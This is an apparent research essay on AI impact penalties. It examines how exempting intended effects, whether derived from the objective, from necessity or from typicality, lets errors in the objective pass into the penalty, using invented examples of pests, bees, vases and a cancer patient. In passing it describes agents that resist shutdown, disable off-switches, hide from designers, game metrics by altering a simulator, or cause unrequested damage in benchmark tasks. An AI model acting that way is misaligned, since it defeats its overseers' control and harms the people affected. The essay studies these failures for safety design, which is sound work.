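One of Lindner and colleagues' three objections to rewarding the finished state is that it can still contain side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the AI ignore them. In an invented example, the benefits of a cure count as 1,000 units of deviation at each step, so the reward per step has to exceed 1,000μ or the AI will undo those benefits. A cautious designer might set the reward at 2,000μ. The AI would then accept almost another 1,000 units of side effects at every step if it could not finish the task otherwise.

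They also object that many tasks have no finished state to reward, a gap their own causal proposal shares. An agent that continues to collect reward after finishing also has a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. A designer might weaken this incentive by counting the reward for a safe vase whether or not the agent is still on. Restarting the baseline reduces this incentive better, since the agent gets its reward once and doesn't need further reward to leave the vase alone. But it is no easier to apply to a task like running a chemical plant, where the agent earns reward all the time.

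### Exempting only what the task requires

*Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), an early version of their paper on the stepwise measure, proposes a criterion that seems to avoid many of these choices. The agent should be penalized for an effect if and only if the effect is unnecessary for achieving the objective. Krakovna and colleagues relied on the balance between reward and penalty to apply this criterion, so they did not have to define "unnecessary".

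A direct definition could go as follows. Let E(π) be the set of effects of a plan π, and let c be the level of û that counts as doing the task. The necessary effects are those that every successful plan has in common:

N(c) = the intersection of E(π) over all plans π with û(π) ≥ c

The penalty then applies to the effects in E(π) that are not in N(c).

For the box-moving robot, the straight route scores 10 and the detour 9. If c is 9, both routes succeed. The only effect they share is the moved box, so the penalty still applies to the broken vase. If c is 9.5, only the straight route succeeds, so the broken vase counts as necessary and is exempt. If c is 0, standing still also succeeds and nothing is exempt. Raising c removes plans from the comparison, so it can add exempt effects but never remove any. If c is set to the maximum of û and only one plan reaches it, all of that plan's effects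 are necessary and therefore exempt.

A common objection to the criterion is that most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as "necessary". A reward function usually measures how well the agent has done without specifying when it has done enough, so an "unnecessary" effect may just be one that comes from optimizing û harder than the designer would like. The definition above has this problem because û ranks the plans but does not contain c, and the choice of c determines whether the robot is penalized for breaking the vase.

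The result also depends on how the designer describes effects. Suppose an omelette needs two eggs and there are three in the kitchen. The agent can break any two, so no single egg breaks under every plan. The literal definition therefore exempts none of them, and the agent is penalized for both eggs it breaks. If the designer instead lists "two eggs are broken" as one effect, it occurs under every plan and is exempt.

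Necessary effects are not always intended, either. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a paper on the logic of intention, starts from the observation that agents do not intend all the side effects they foresee. It argues that someone can intend one thing without intending another that is necessarily equivalent to it. A cure for cancer, for instance, would reduce the income of hospitals that treat cancer. Perhaps no plan for a cure could avoid this, but nobody wants the cure for that reason. Exempting the effect still seems right, because a designer who wants the cure has to accept it.

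A more serious problem is that some intended effects are not necessary for success. The agent at the conveyor belt can collect its 50 points and then put the vase back. This plan succeeds at any c up to 50 but ends with a broken vase, so not all successful plans leave the vase intact. The criterion therefore doesn't exempt saving the vase, and under the inaction baseline the agent still has a reason to put it back. Likewise, if û rewards the discovery of a cure, the patients' survival is not necessary for the reward. A necessity test therefore works better for the means to a task, like the eggs, than for the benefits the task was meant to produce. A designer could fix this by rewarding every state in which the vase is safe, but this would be the same as Vika's proposal.

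In practice, it is much easier to show that an effect is unnecessary than that it is necessary, because one successful plan without the effect is enough, while a proof of necessity has to cover every plan. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides many examples with coding agents. In one task, a user wanted a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same content twice. An agent met the second requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had never asked it to modify.

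Chen and colleagues ran two fixed programs after each attempt, one to test whether the agent had done the task and one to test for a particular harm. On 150 tasks, frontier agents did the task correctly 95% of the time on average, but did so without the harm only 37% of the time. Each success without the harm shows that the harm was unnecessary in that task. The percentages don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use, because the researchers built the benchmark by searching for small changes to tasks that led an agent to cause damage. Each task also needed its own harm test, rather than a general test of whether a harm was necessary.

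### Listing the permitted changes

The most direct way to exempt the intended effects is to list the changes the agent may make and penalize all others. For the vase-painting robot, the list might contain only the colour of the vases. The agent only has to recognize the changes on the list, so it needs no causal graph or comparison of plans. If the designer forgets to list a change, the agent usually leaves some useful work undone but does no damage, although under an inaction baseline it may try to undo a benefit that isn't listed.

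*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses such lists to evaluate language-model agents on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has goal conditions, which determine whether the agent succeeded, and a separate list of permitted changes. Collateral damage is any change the agent made that is neither on this list nor one of a few bookkeeping operations. For instance, an agent permitted to reschedule one meeting in a series is not permitted to cancel the series. The paper uses the lists to measure behaviour, not to penalize it during training, but a penalty could exempt the same changes.

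Of 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2% included a change outside the list. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, for which the list was empty because the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included a change outside the list.

Designers could not have derived these lists from the goal conditions alone. For example, the condition that a meeting now starts at 11 a.m. does not specify whether the agent may send new invitations to guests outside the company. A list copied from û contains only the changes that û rewards, so any other entry requires another source of information. The wording also determines how much of û goes into the list, so "the vases may change colour" uses less of it than "the vases may turn red".

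The table compares the five constructions, with conditioning split into its two main versions. The last column gives a weakness that remains even when û is correct.

| Construction | What the designer supplies | What is exempt | What comes from û | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the output O | An output channel and a backup that could send the same message | The message and all its consequences | Nothing directly, but û shapes the message | The message itself can be dangerous |
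| Conditioning on the announcement A | A test of success that AI-off worlds sometimes pass | Success and whatever normally accompanies it | A rough description of success | Mistaken announcements may outnumber real successes |
| Causal consequences | A goal state and a causal graph | Effects of the goal state | The goal state | The result depends on the detail of the graph, and some tasks have no goal state |
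| Reward | A reward for every finished state, or a baseline that restarts with each reward | Effects that the reward outweighs, or everything done before the restart | The whole reward, or only its timing | Neither version suits tasks that pay continuously |
| Necessity | A level c of û and a way to describe effects | Effects common to all plans that reach c | The value of each plan | Benefits that the agent can undo after its reward are not exempt |
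| List of permitted changes | The list | The changes on it | Anything from nothing to the whole list, depending on where the designer gets it | Omissions block useful work or encourage offsetting |

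## How an error in the objective passes into the penalty

Most of these constructions use û, at least in part, to decide which effects R leaves out. An error in û can therefore change what the agent pays for as well as what it earns. A simplified penalty makes this easier to follow. Describe the world by a list of features, let Δ_i be the change in feature i relative to the baseline, and let w_i be the weight on each unit of that change. With no exemption,

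R = sum over all i of w_i × |Δ_i|

An exemption deletes some of these terms. Let E(û) be the set of features that the designer exempts because û rewards changes in them. Then

R = sum over all i not in E(û) of w_i × |Δ_i|

and the agent maximises û − μR as before.

Now suppose û mistakenly rewards a harmful change in some feature h, at r points per unit. Without the exemption, each unit of harm is worth r − μw_h to the agent, so any μ above r/w_h removes the incentive. But because û rewards this change, h belongs to E(û) and its term drops out of R. The mistake that rewards the harm therefore also removes the penalty for it, and each unit of harm is worth r to the agent at every μ.

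Choosing a bad weight is a much milder error than making a mistaken exemption. If w_h is half what it should be, the designer can restore the penalty on h by doubling μ, although this also doubles every other penalty. An exemption sets w_h to zero, so increasing μ can't restore the penalty on h.

### Pests and bees

A constructed example, with invented numbers, shows the effect. A field contains 100 pests and 100 bees, and the designer wants to get rid of the pests. They write û as the percentage of all insects removed, perhaps because their traps count insects without telling the species apart. Each insect lost, of either kind, adds 0.6 to R. The agent has two plans:

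- Plan A removes 90 pests and no bees, which is 45% of the insects. Its û is 45 and its R is 54.
- Plan B removes 90 pests and 90 bees, which is 90% of the insects. Its û is 90 and its R is 108.

With no exemption, A scores 45 − 54μ and B scores exactly twice that, 90 − 108μ. When μ is below about 0.83, both scores are positive and the agent chooses B. When μ is higher, both are negative and the agent does nothing. No value of μ makes the agent choose A, because each pest and each bee adds half a point to the score and subtracts 0.6μ.

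Suppose there is also a Plan C, which removes 95 of each kind and pollutes the water supply, at an additional charge of 60. With μ at 1, the scores are:

| Plan | û | Nothing exempt | Pests exempt | All insects exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: 90 pests | 45 | −9 | 45 | 45 |
| B: 90 pests, 90 bees | 90 | −18 | 36 | 90 |
| C: 95 of each, polluted water | 95 | −79 | −22 | 35 |

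If the designer exempts pests, the agent chooses A. The objective is still wrong, since it rewards dead bees as much as dead pests, but killing a bee now adds more to the penalty than to the reward. So a correct exemption can make up for an incorrect objective, as it does here at every μ above 0.83. But nobody could have derived that exemption from û, because û doesn't distinguish pests from bees.

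If the designer exempts what û rewards, the exemption covers all insects and the agent prefers B to A at every μ. With nothing exempt and μ at 1, the agent was useless but killed no bees. The designer added the exemption to make the agent useful, but it now kills 90 bees as well.

A more detailed list of features wouldn't help. If R counted pests and bees separately, û would still give equal credit for both, so a rule that exempts whatever û rewards would exempt both.

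The penalty still leads the agent to reject Plan C, which earns 5 points more than B but is penalized 60μ for polluting the water, so it scores lower than B at any μ above about 0.08. The penalty for polluting the water is intact because the objective doesn't mention water.

The example is harsh in giving pests and bees the same weight. If each bee counted as 2 units, Plan B would score 90 − 234μ with no exemption, and the agent would choose A for any μ between 0.25 and 0.83. An exemption for all insects would remove this range as well. A designer who had thought carefully enough about bees to give them a higher weight would probably not have counted them in û, but someone else might have set the weights.

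Some errors also make no difference. *All's Well That Ends Well*, which studies penalties that depend only on an agent's final impact on its environment, proves necessary and sufficient conditions for the best plan to stay the same despite a misspecification. In the field, with pests exempt and μ at 1, the agent prefers A to B whenever the weight on bees is above 0.5, so setting the weight to 6 when it should be 0.6 doesn't change the agent's choice.

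### Which errors pass through

Whether an error reaches the penalty depends on how E(û) differs from E(u*), the set that the designer would exempt if they could read it off the intended objective. Four kinds of error have different results:

| Error in û | In the field | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | û rewards dead bees | The harm is exempt, so the error passes through |
| Too much of the right thing | û keeps rising after enough pests are gone | The excess is exempt, unless the exemption has a cap |
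| Forgotten side condition | û leaves out the water | The charge remains, unless the harm lies downstream of an exempt goal |
| Forgotten benefit | û leaves out the larger harvest | The benefit counts as impact, so the agent may undo it |

If the objective tells a robot to paint vases red when the designer wanted them blue, the exemption for intended effects covers red paint. The robot can then paint every vase in the building the wrong color without penalty.

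Measurement errors also pass into the penalty, though perhaps only in part. Marklund and colleagues' energy-grid agent earns reward for a low number of outages. If the designer exempts a fall in that number, the agent incurs no penalty for the fall itself. But it lowers the number by loosening safety thresholds and altering a simulator, and the penalty still applies to those changes because they affect other features. The penalty can therefore discourage a bad method even when the bad result is exempt.

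This depends on how the designer builds the exemption. An exemption that also covers the consequences of the goal would exempt the blackout, because a blackout can follow from the shutdowns that no longer happen. An exemption that covers whatever the task requires can be worse. In the off-switch test of Turner and colleagues, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so this exemption, read literally, would cover the act that the experimenters most wanted to discourage.

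**Too much of the right thing.** Here û and u* agree about which feature should change and disagree about how far. The paperclip AI of Armstrong and Levinstein is supposed to make paperclips, so even a designer who could read E(u*) would exempt some of them. A plain list of exempt features can't express "some". The exemption needs a cap, N, so that the charge on paperclips becomes

w × max(0, number made − N)

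Suppose each paperclip earns 1 point and counts as 2 units of impact, with μ = 1 and N = 100. The first 100 paperclips are worth 1 point each to the agent and the 101st is worth −1, so the agent stops at 100. Without the cap, every paperclip is worth 1 point before subtracting anything for the paperclip's materials.

An upper bound on û has much the same effect. But in either case somebody has to know how many paperclips are enough, and a designer who forgot to put a limit in û has no limit to copy into the exemption. The penalty still gives some protection because it counts the iron the agent digs up and the land it clears, so the agent may stop when the penalty for the next batch exceeds the reward. When this happens depends on the size of û and μ, and the number of paperclips made by then may be far from the number the designer wanted.

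An exemption handles a **forgotten side condition** better than any other error in the objective, as with the vase and the polluted water. The designer didn't think of the water, so it is in neither û nor E(û), and the penalty applies when the agent pollutes it.

The exception is a harm that follows from the goal itself. Suppose the designer corrects û so that it is the percentage of pests removed, and exempts the loss of pests and whatever that loss causes. Some birds near the field eat these pests. If the agent removes 90% of the pests, the birds starve, which adds 30 units of impact. If it removes 70%, the birds have enough to eat. When R includes the birds and μ is 1, removing 90% scores 60 and removing 70% scores 70, so the agent leaves food for the birds. But the exemption covers the birds, because they starve from the loss of the pests. Removing 90% then scores 90, so the agent does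 that and the birds die. The objective has the right target, and its only fault is that it omits the birds. That omission would have been harmless if the danger to the birds had come from how the agent removed the pests instead of from the loss of the pests.

**Forgotten benefit.** A forgotten benefit makes the exemption cover too little, whereas in the other three cases the risk is that it covers too much. Fewer pests mean a larger harvest, but û doesn't reward the harvest, so the extra grain counts as impact. Under an inaction baseline, the agent can collect its reward for reducing the pests and then spoil the extra grain to lower its penalty. Lindner and colleagues blame this kind of omission for offsetting.

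The same omission can also affect how the agent does the task. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that an AI could meet the goal of curing a patient's cancer by killing the patient, which would leave no living cancer cells. An impact penalty ought to prevent this, since a death is a large change, but it can favor killing her if the designer exempts the disappearance of the cancer cells and forgets to exempt her survival. Suppose the patient would die in a year if the AI did nothing, and a cure would give her another 30 years. Let R be the number of years in which she is alive when she would have been dead, or dead when she would have been alive. Then R is 1 if the AI kills her today and 30 if it cures her. Both actions remove the cancer and therefore have the same û, so the agent prefers to kill her at every μ above zero.

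A stepwise baseline that includes predicted effects has the same problem, because she would still die within the year if the agent did nothing from the previous step onwards. Without the penalty, the agent would at least have been indifferent.

Some forgotten benefits are ones nobody could have expected a designer to list. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere at no cost while doing its other work. The agent should do this, but a penalty that ignores whether an impact is good or bad discourages it.

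### When the objective is right about what it mentions

A result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is the best theoretical support for exempting what û rewards, and it makes the main assumption explicit. They divide the attributes people care about into those that û mentions and those it doesn't. The robot may change the mentioned attributes freely but must keep every unmentioned one at its starting value. This is the exempt-set penalty with all the mentioned attributes in E(û) and an unlimited μ.

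They then let û equal the person's true utility with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their starting values. Those attributes have their starting values in every state the robot can reach, so û equals the true utility in all of those states, and any gain in one is a gain in the other. This one-line proof shows that the setup prevents the failure described in the rest of their paper, in which an agent ruins whatever its objective leaves out.

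It requires û to be correct about the attributes that û does include. The paper's example of a content recommendation system can show how much this matters. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents people's limited attention, so increasing one eventually requires reducing another. The objective includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

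Suppose the system starts with ad revenue at 1, engagement at 5, diversity at 5 and well-being at 7. (These starting values are invented.) The total is 18 and the squares add up to exactly 100. Three things can happen:

- If the agent can change all four, it reduces diversity and well-being to zero to make room for the other two. The total falls to 14.1.
- If diversity and well-being have to stay where they are, the agent balances revenue against engagement, and the total rises to 19.2.
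- If they have to stay where they are but û mistakenly counts revenue ten times as heavily as engagement, the agent gives up nearly all the engagement for revenue. The total falls to 17.6.

In the last case, the restriction on impact works perfectly, and neither unmentioned attribute changes. The designer still ends up worse off than at the start, because the whole loss comes from the attributes that the agent was free to change.

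Mentioning more attributes doesn't necessarily help. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same framework and considers an agent trained to care about all the attributes that people care about. It finds conditions under which the agent's objective can still be partly or even fully catastrophic. It illustrates this with a world that varies along a single line, where the objective ranks highest the state that people rank lowest. Under weak optimisation the probabilities fluctuate, but as optimisation gets stronger, all the probability eventually concentrates around the worst state. An exemption that covered everything in such an objective would leave R with no terms, so the agent would not be penalised for any change that anyone cared about. The designer might not notice, because the list of attributes was complete.

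Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also expect the other half of the scheme, keeping a large and unknown set of attributes constant, to remain hard. Existing methods try to do this by limiting overall change to the world, which made exemptions for intended effects necessary.

### How much protection remains

A safeguard that fails in some cases can still be worth having if another safeguard works in those cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) discusses this approach, known as defence in depth, and shows how much it depends on whether the safeguards fail in the same cases. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, which is no better than having one safeguard.

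Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. Impact penalties weren't among the seven, but the arithmetic applies to them too. Let p be the chance that û is wrong in a way that leads to harm, and q the chance that the penalty fails to prevent the harm for some unrelated reason. Let c be the share of errors in û that the exemption copies into the penalty. Then

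chance that both fail = p × (c + (1 − c) × q)

With p and q both at 10%, the results are:

| Share of errors copied (c) | Chance that both fail | Failures of û that the penalty catches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% |
| One third | 4% | 60% |
| All | 10% | None |

So copying a third of the errors makes a joint failure four times as likely. It also limits what a designer can gain by improving the rest of the penalty. If c stays at one third and those improvements cut q from 10% to 1%, the chance of a joint failure falls from 4% to 3.4%. Halving c while leaving q at 10% reduces it to 2.5%. This fits Dung and Mai's argument that researchers should often prefer a technique with less correlated failures to one that fails less often.

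These percentages are invented, and c depends on which errors designers make. Wrong targets and uncapped excess raise c, but forgotten side conditions mostly don't, because the agent is still penalized for violating them. If nine errors in ten were forgotten side conditions and the exemption copied only the remaining one, c would be 10% and the chance of a joint failure about 2%.

The formula probably makes the penalty look better than it is, for two reasons. First, it assumes that a failed penalty just doesn't help, but when the specification leaves out a benefit, the penalty causes the harm. The objective of the agent that puts the vase back on the conveyor belt caused no trouble until somebody added a penalty. Second, the formula treats the two failures as independent, but the agent searches its plans for the highest value of û − μR. A plan scores higher if û overrates it and R underpenalizes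 it, so a capable agent may find cases where both are wrong more often than chance would suggest, even if the exemption copies no errors from the objective.

### Are aims easier to define than harms?

In a 2018 list of requirements for impact measures, Alexander Turner warned about shared points of failure. (He no longer endorses grading impact measures by this list.) Designers want an impact measure because they suspect that their attempt to give the agent the right values will fail. If they build the measure on that same attempt, it will be at least as wrong as the attempt is.

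A contributor to the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* similarly argues that splitting a problem in two leaves two smaller problems only if the parts don't rely on each other. The contributor expected impact measures to be part of implementing a solution to alignment, but doubted that solving them separately would bring that solution any closer.

Turner was mainly concerned with measures that depend on a learned model of human preferences in general. An exemption needs much less information about preferences, because it covers only the intended effects of one task. His argument, which is about limiting damage rather than filling gaps, still applies to that information, as in the example of the bees.

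Armstrong and Levinstein in effect reply that good effects are easier to define than bad ones. A designer who tries to list the harms has to keep extending the list as the AI becomes more powerful. They might start by banning killing people, then have to ban imprisoning them, and later ban any loss of happiness or perceived liberty. The list of wanted effects doesn't grow in this way, so it makes sense for the designer to specify that short list and use a general penalty to cover the long list of unwanted effects.

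This seems right as an argument for filling gaps in an otherwise correct objective. It amounts to claiming that most errors are forgotten side conditions, so that c is small. Lindner and colleagues similarly say that designers are more likely to misspecify the surroundings than the task. But the argument only compares two difficulties, and the easier one may still be hard. A more powerful AI can do more kinds of harm, and it can also find more ways to satisfy a badly worded aim. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's own examples, a weak AI that has to filter spam will analyse messages, while a very powerful one could also shut down the internet.

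The reply also doesn't answer Turner's objection, which is about cases where the designer did get the aim wrong. In those cases, however rare, a copied exemption gives no protection from the mistaken effect. The two sides may disagree partly because they expect the penalty to do different things. *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* suggests that some critics fault impact measures for failing to do something nobody intended them to do. But here Armstrong and Levinstein did intend the penalty to limit damage, since they wanted an AI to be safe even with a dangerous goal.

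Their position is more consistent than it first appears. The dangerous goals in their paper are mostly reasonable tasks, such as making paperclips or filtering spam, which an AI might take too far or carry out by terrible methods. A bound on û deals with the first danger and the penalty on everything else deals with much of the second, but neither helps if the AI has the wrong target.

Impact penalties rest on the presumption, which Amodei and colleagues share, that a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. An exemption sets this presumption aside for the changes that û rewards. There is good reason to do so if û is right, but a wrong target is serious because the exempt change may then be no better than a random one, and the agent will pursue it as far as it can.

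It may be impossible to reduce c to zero. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Victoria Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of what people value. If she is right, every useful penalty uses some information about human preferences, and designers can only choose how much to use and where to get it.

Taking the exemption from û also has advantages. Turner and colleagues expect designers to correct the objective as mistakes appear, and the same correction would fix the exemption. The penalty also still applies when the agent disables its off-switch or hides from its designers, unless the exemption covers these as means to the task. This may be enough protection for the vase-painting robot, since somebody can notice the red vases, change the objective to blue, and have the robot repaint them.

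Correcting û does not, however, bring back the 90 bees that died in the field. If no effects had been exempt from the penalty and μ had been 1, both the bees and the pests would still be alive.

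## Whether intended effects can be identified without human values

The agent in the field killed the bees because its designer had derived the exemption from a faulty û. Perhaps a designer could instead use some neutral fact about an effect to decide whether it belongs to the task. The designer would then need to take only the bare task, such as "paint the cars pink", from the objective.

A test like this has to avoid value-laden categories. *Value-laden*, an entry by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online encyclopedia Arbital, applies the term to any category that an agent couldn't reliably identify without a lot of complicated information about what people want. "Important side effect" is one such category. If a cancer cure raises a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, this probably doesn't matter, but the same rise in serotonin might change her emotional state.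 An AI could know exactly what both chemicals do in the body without knowing which change people would mind.

Yudkowsky hopes that impact in general is simpler than important impact. A category that includes everything people care about, along with much that they don't, may have a smoother boundary than one that includes only what they care about. He compares this to a library of every possible book, which contains less information than a library with a single book. This is a good argument for penalizing all change. But exempting intended effects removes part of the category, so the penalty stays simple only if a short rule can identify which effects to exempt.

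### Exempting what most ways of doing the task share

Exempting every consequence of painting the cars pink would also exempt the spread of self-replicating pink paint. People can easily distinguish that from drivers noticing that their cars are pink, because only the spread of the paint is a disaster. However, a designer who uses this distinction to decide what to exempt is judging how bad the effects are, which the impact penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

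Yudkowsky tentatively suggested a more abstract difference between intended effects and side effects. Most ways of painting cars pink lead people to see pink cars, and only a few produce paint that keeps replicating. The impact penalty could therefore exempt consequences that most ways of doing the task share, and penalize those that only a few ways produce.

He didn't give a formula, but one version would be as follows. Give each plan π that completes the task a weight m(π), with the weights adding up to 1. Then for any effect e,

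share(e) = sum of m(π) over the plans that cause e

and e is exempt if its share reaches some threshold θ, say 60%. People noticing their pink cars has a share close to 1, so it is exempt and the AI has no reason to blur their vision. Replication has a small share, so the AI is penalized for it.

If θ is 1 and every plan has some weight, this is the necessity test again. Lowering θ fixes two of that test's faults. The necessity test failed to exempt the vase saved from the conveyor belt, but most ways of taking a vase off a belt presumably leave it off, so the typicality test does exempt it. And when an omelette needs any two of three eggs, each egg breaks in two of the three possible choices, so a threshold of 60% exempts it. (It exempts all three eggs together, too, so a cook who drops the spare one pays nothing.)

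The test doesn't correct a wrong target. If û mistakenly rewards red vases, every plan that completes the task produces red vases, so the paint is exempt. The test also doesn't protect the birds that starve when the agent removes 90% of the pests, because they starve whatever method the agent uses. It does help with harms that only an unusual plan would cause, such as those from a device that the agent has connected to start when the last car turns pink.

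Yudkowsky also raised the counterexample of an AI asked to shut down a nuclear plant. The AI should prevent a release of radioactivity, not aim for the amount that a typical shutdown would release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical shutdown releases 10 units and the AI can reduce this to zero by giving up 1 point of û. With no exemption, it prevents the release whenever μ is above 0.1. If the first 10 units are exempt, it keeps the point and releases all 10 units, whatever the value of μ. Penalizing any departure from the typical amount would be even worse, because the AI would then have a reason to add radioactivity to a clean shutdown.

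The designer could permit less than the typical amount of an effect but not more. That works for radioactivity, where less is better, but a cure that saves more patients than a typical cure should not be penalized for the extra survivors. Choosing the right rule for each effect requires knowing whether people prefer more or less of it.

If most ways of doing a task cause the same harm, exempting that harm can also undo the penalty's best feature, which is that it protects things the designer forgot to mention. Suppose û correctly counts only pests, and the designer forgot to mention bees. A penalty that exempts only the loss of pests would still protect the bees. But if nine of the ten available ways to remove pests are sprays that also kill bees, and all ten have equal weight, dead bees have a share of 90% and become exempt.

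### Which ways of doing the task count

The result depends heavily on the weights m. Suppose there are four ways to paint a car: a brush, a spray gun, a dipping tank and nanomachines. With equal weights, replication has a share of 25%. If someone lists a hundred designs of nanomachine as separate plans, replication's share rises to 97%, and the test exempts it. Facts about cars and paint don't determine how finely to divide the plans. The shares would also change as an AI became more capable and had more plans available.

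Giving simpler plans more weight would limit this kind of double counting, but simple plans aren't necessarily safe, since the simplest way to stop a reactor may be to wreck it.

The most promising choice is to weight each plan by how often people use it. This gives sensible answers in both of Yudkowsky's cases, since nobody paints cars with self-replicating machines and engineers shut down reactors carefully. An AI could learn the frequencies by observation, without asking anyone what they want. But people do these things carefully because they care about the results, so the frequencies contain information about their values. Using them may produce a better exemption, and one less dependent on û, but the test is no longer value-neutral. It also helps little with a task that nobody has managed before, such as curing cancer.

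A commenter on the online article *Low impact* doubts that low impact has a clean theoretical definition and would prefer an agent that learns which changes are important.

### Neutral, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, the first author of *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, thinks the difficulty is a general one. Commenting on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a 2018 post by TurnTrout, he wrote that an impact measure can hardly meet three requirements at once:

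- It is objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values.
- It is safe, meaning that it prevents any catastrophic plan.
- It is non-trivial, meaning that the AI can still do some useful things.

Any two of neutrality, safety and usefulness are easy to satisfy in principle. Shah's example of a measure that is neutral and safe but useless is a constant penalty of 1.01 on every action except doing nothing. If û runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing is worth 0, the agent can get at most −0.01 by acting, so it never acts. Having no penalty is neutral and allows useful work, but it isn't safe. A penalty based on complete and correct knowledge of human values could be safe and useful, but it would not be neutral.

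To show why a measure can't be safe, useful and neutral about human values all at once, Shah imagined a world where people cared enormously about remaining the best players of board games. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best human Go players, would have been a catastrophe there. A safe measure would have to forbid it in that world, and a useful one should allow it in ours. A neutral measure can't do both, because the program does the same thing in both worlds.

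Turner replied that people's goals don't take this form. An AI could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it later, for instance by switching it off, whereas real catastrophes destroy people's ability to get what they want. Another participant answered that some goals may well take this form, such as never causing a single instance of extreme suffering.

Shah later made the stronger claim that no measure can satisfy all three requirements, but said he hadn't proved it. Turner warned him against confusing "it can't be done" with "I don't see how to do it". Shah then restated his claim as a challenge to anyone proposing an impact measure to explain why the argument doesn't apply to it. This is a more reasonable use of the argument, since his examples show what a neutral measure can miss but don't rule out every possible measure.

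Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, gives a more ordinary example. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and the fastest route knocks a bucket of water into it. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. Whether the robot can undo the spill depends on what people care about:

- If only the quantity matters, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool.
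- If someone balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them takes a lot of difficult work.
- If it is the water from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, nobody can restore it.

The typicality test gives the same answer for all three buckets, because the available routes across the pool are the same.

Some neutral measures do better than this. In the online discussion of the case, one participant pointed out that the wrong salt balance might later make a nuclear reactor explode, which is a large physical difference whether or not anyone minds. Another suggested counting the cost of recreating the contents, which is high for a carefully balanced mixture. Both ideas distinguish the industrial water from ordinary water, but they don't work well for the bathwater, which has no further use and is irreplaceable because of its history. The widow's grief would also be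 a later consequence, but there is no reason for a neutral measure to count it more than equally strong delight.

The robot could always walk round the bucket, and Turner saw no real risk in that. Armstrong replied that the robot sometimes has to kick it. More generally, almost any action is a disaster according to some conceivable set of values, so an agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing. In another post, he imagined values by which turning on a yellow light is far worse than starting a nuclear war. An AI that tried to have a low impact by every possible standard would have to consider these values too. It seems right to exclude them as absurd, but doing so requires some idea of which values are reasonable.

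The same problem arises in the chemical plant described by Lindner and colleagues, where the AI chooses the reaction with the smallest mass of waste even if the waste is toxic. Releasing some waste is a normal part of making chemicals, so a designer might want to exempt it. But a typicality test would also exempt toxic waste if most of the available reactions produced it.

Exempting oxygen and penalizing toxic waste would be better, but calling something toxic may involve a value judgment. Arbital uses "poison" as an example of a value-laden category. What a substance does to the body is a matter of fact, but whether this makes it a poison depends partly on how people judge the effect, and they might disagree about vodka. Lindner and colleagues note that attainable utility preservation can include such judgments, because the designer can choose value functions that reflect how much each side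 effect matters. The designer can also get those functions wrong, and Lindner and colleagues consider how to specify them an open problem.

Designing an impact penalty requires human values even before anyone considers exempting intended effects. *Low impact agency* discusses an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. To get a sensible measure of impact, the designer has to choose variables that matter to people.

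### How much of human values an exemption needs

If some information about values is unavoidable, the next question is how much. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, asked Krakovna about a butterfly whose wingbeat changes the Earth's weather a year later. He thought this probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but deliberately directing a hurricane at a major city should, and he wondered what distinguishes the two other than that people care about one of them. Krakovna said that she pretty much agreed with Shah, although she wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example.

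Krakovna didn't think it was especially important for an impact measure to be value-neutral. Designers could include human preferences in how the measure represents the world, in the weights it gives to different options, or both. She wasn't sure this would be easier than teaching an AI human values in general, but a separate low-impact term in the reward might be easier to understand than a single function that covers everything.

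This advantage seems especially relevant to exemptions. If the field agent's designer had to approve a written list, they might see the entry "all insects" and think of the bees. The same mistake would be harder to notice inside a large learned reward function. But a designer who is wrong about what the traps count might miss the error and approve the list.

In his 2018 list of requirements, Turner was less optimistic about using values at all. He argued that a robust value-sensitive impact measure would already amount to full alignment, because an agent that maximised the negative of the measure would be aligned. If so, anyone who could build the measure would not need a separate û.

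Turner stated the important assumption that the measure shows which direction is good. Let V be the value to people of everything an agent changes, positive for improvements and negative for harm. If the measure is R = −V, then maximising −R means maximising V, and the claim holds. But a measure that penalises only harm would be R = max(0, −V). Its lowest value is zero, which an agent can reach by doing nothing, provided that doing nothing is harmless. Such an agent would be safe, but it would never cure anyone. A value-sensitive measure therefore doesn't have to amount to alignment, although one that identified every harm would still need a great deal of information about values.

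An exemption for one task requires much less information about human values. If pests are exempt, an agent in the field that only minimised R would have no reason to prefer removing the pests to standing still. The exemption doesn't specify whether removing pests is worthwhile, or how the value of bees compares with that of clean water.

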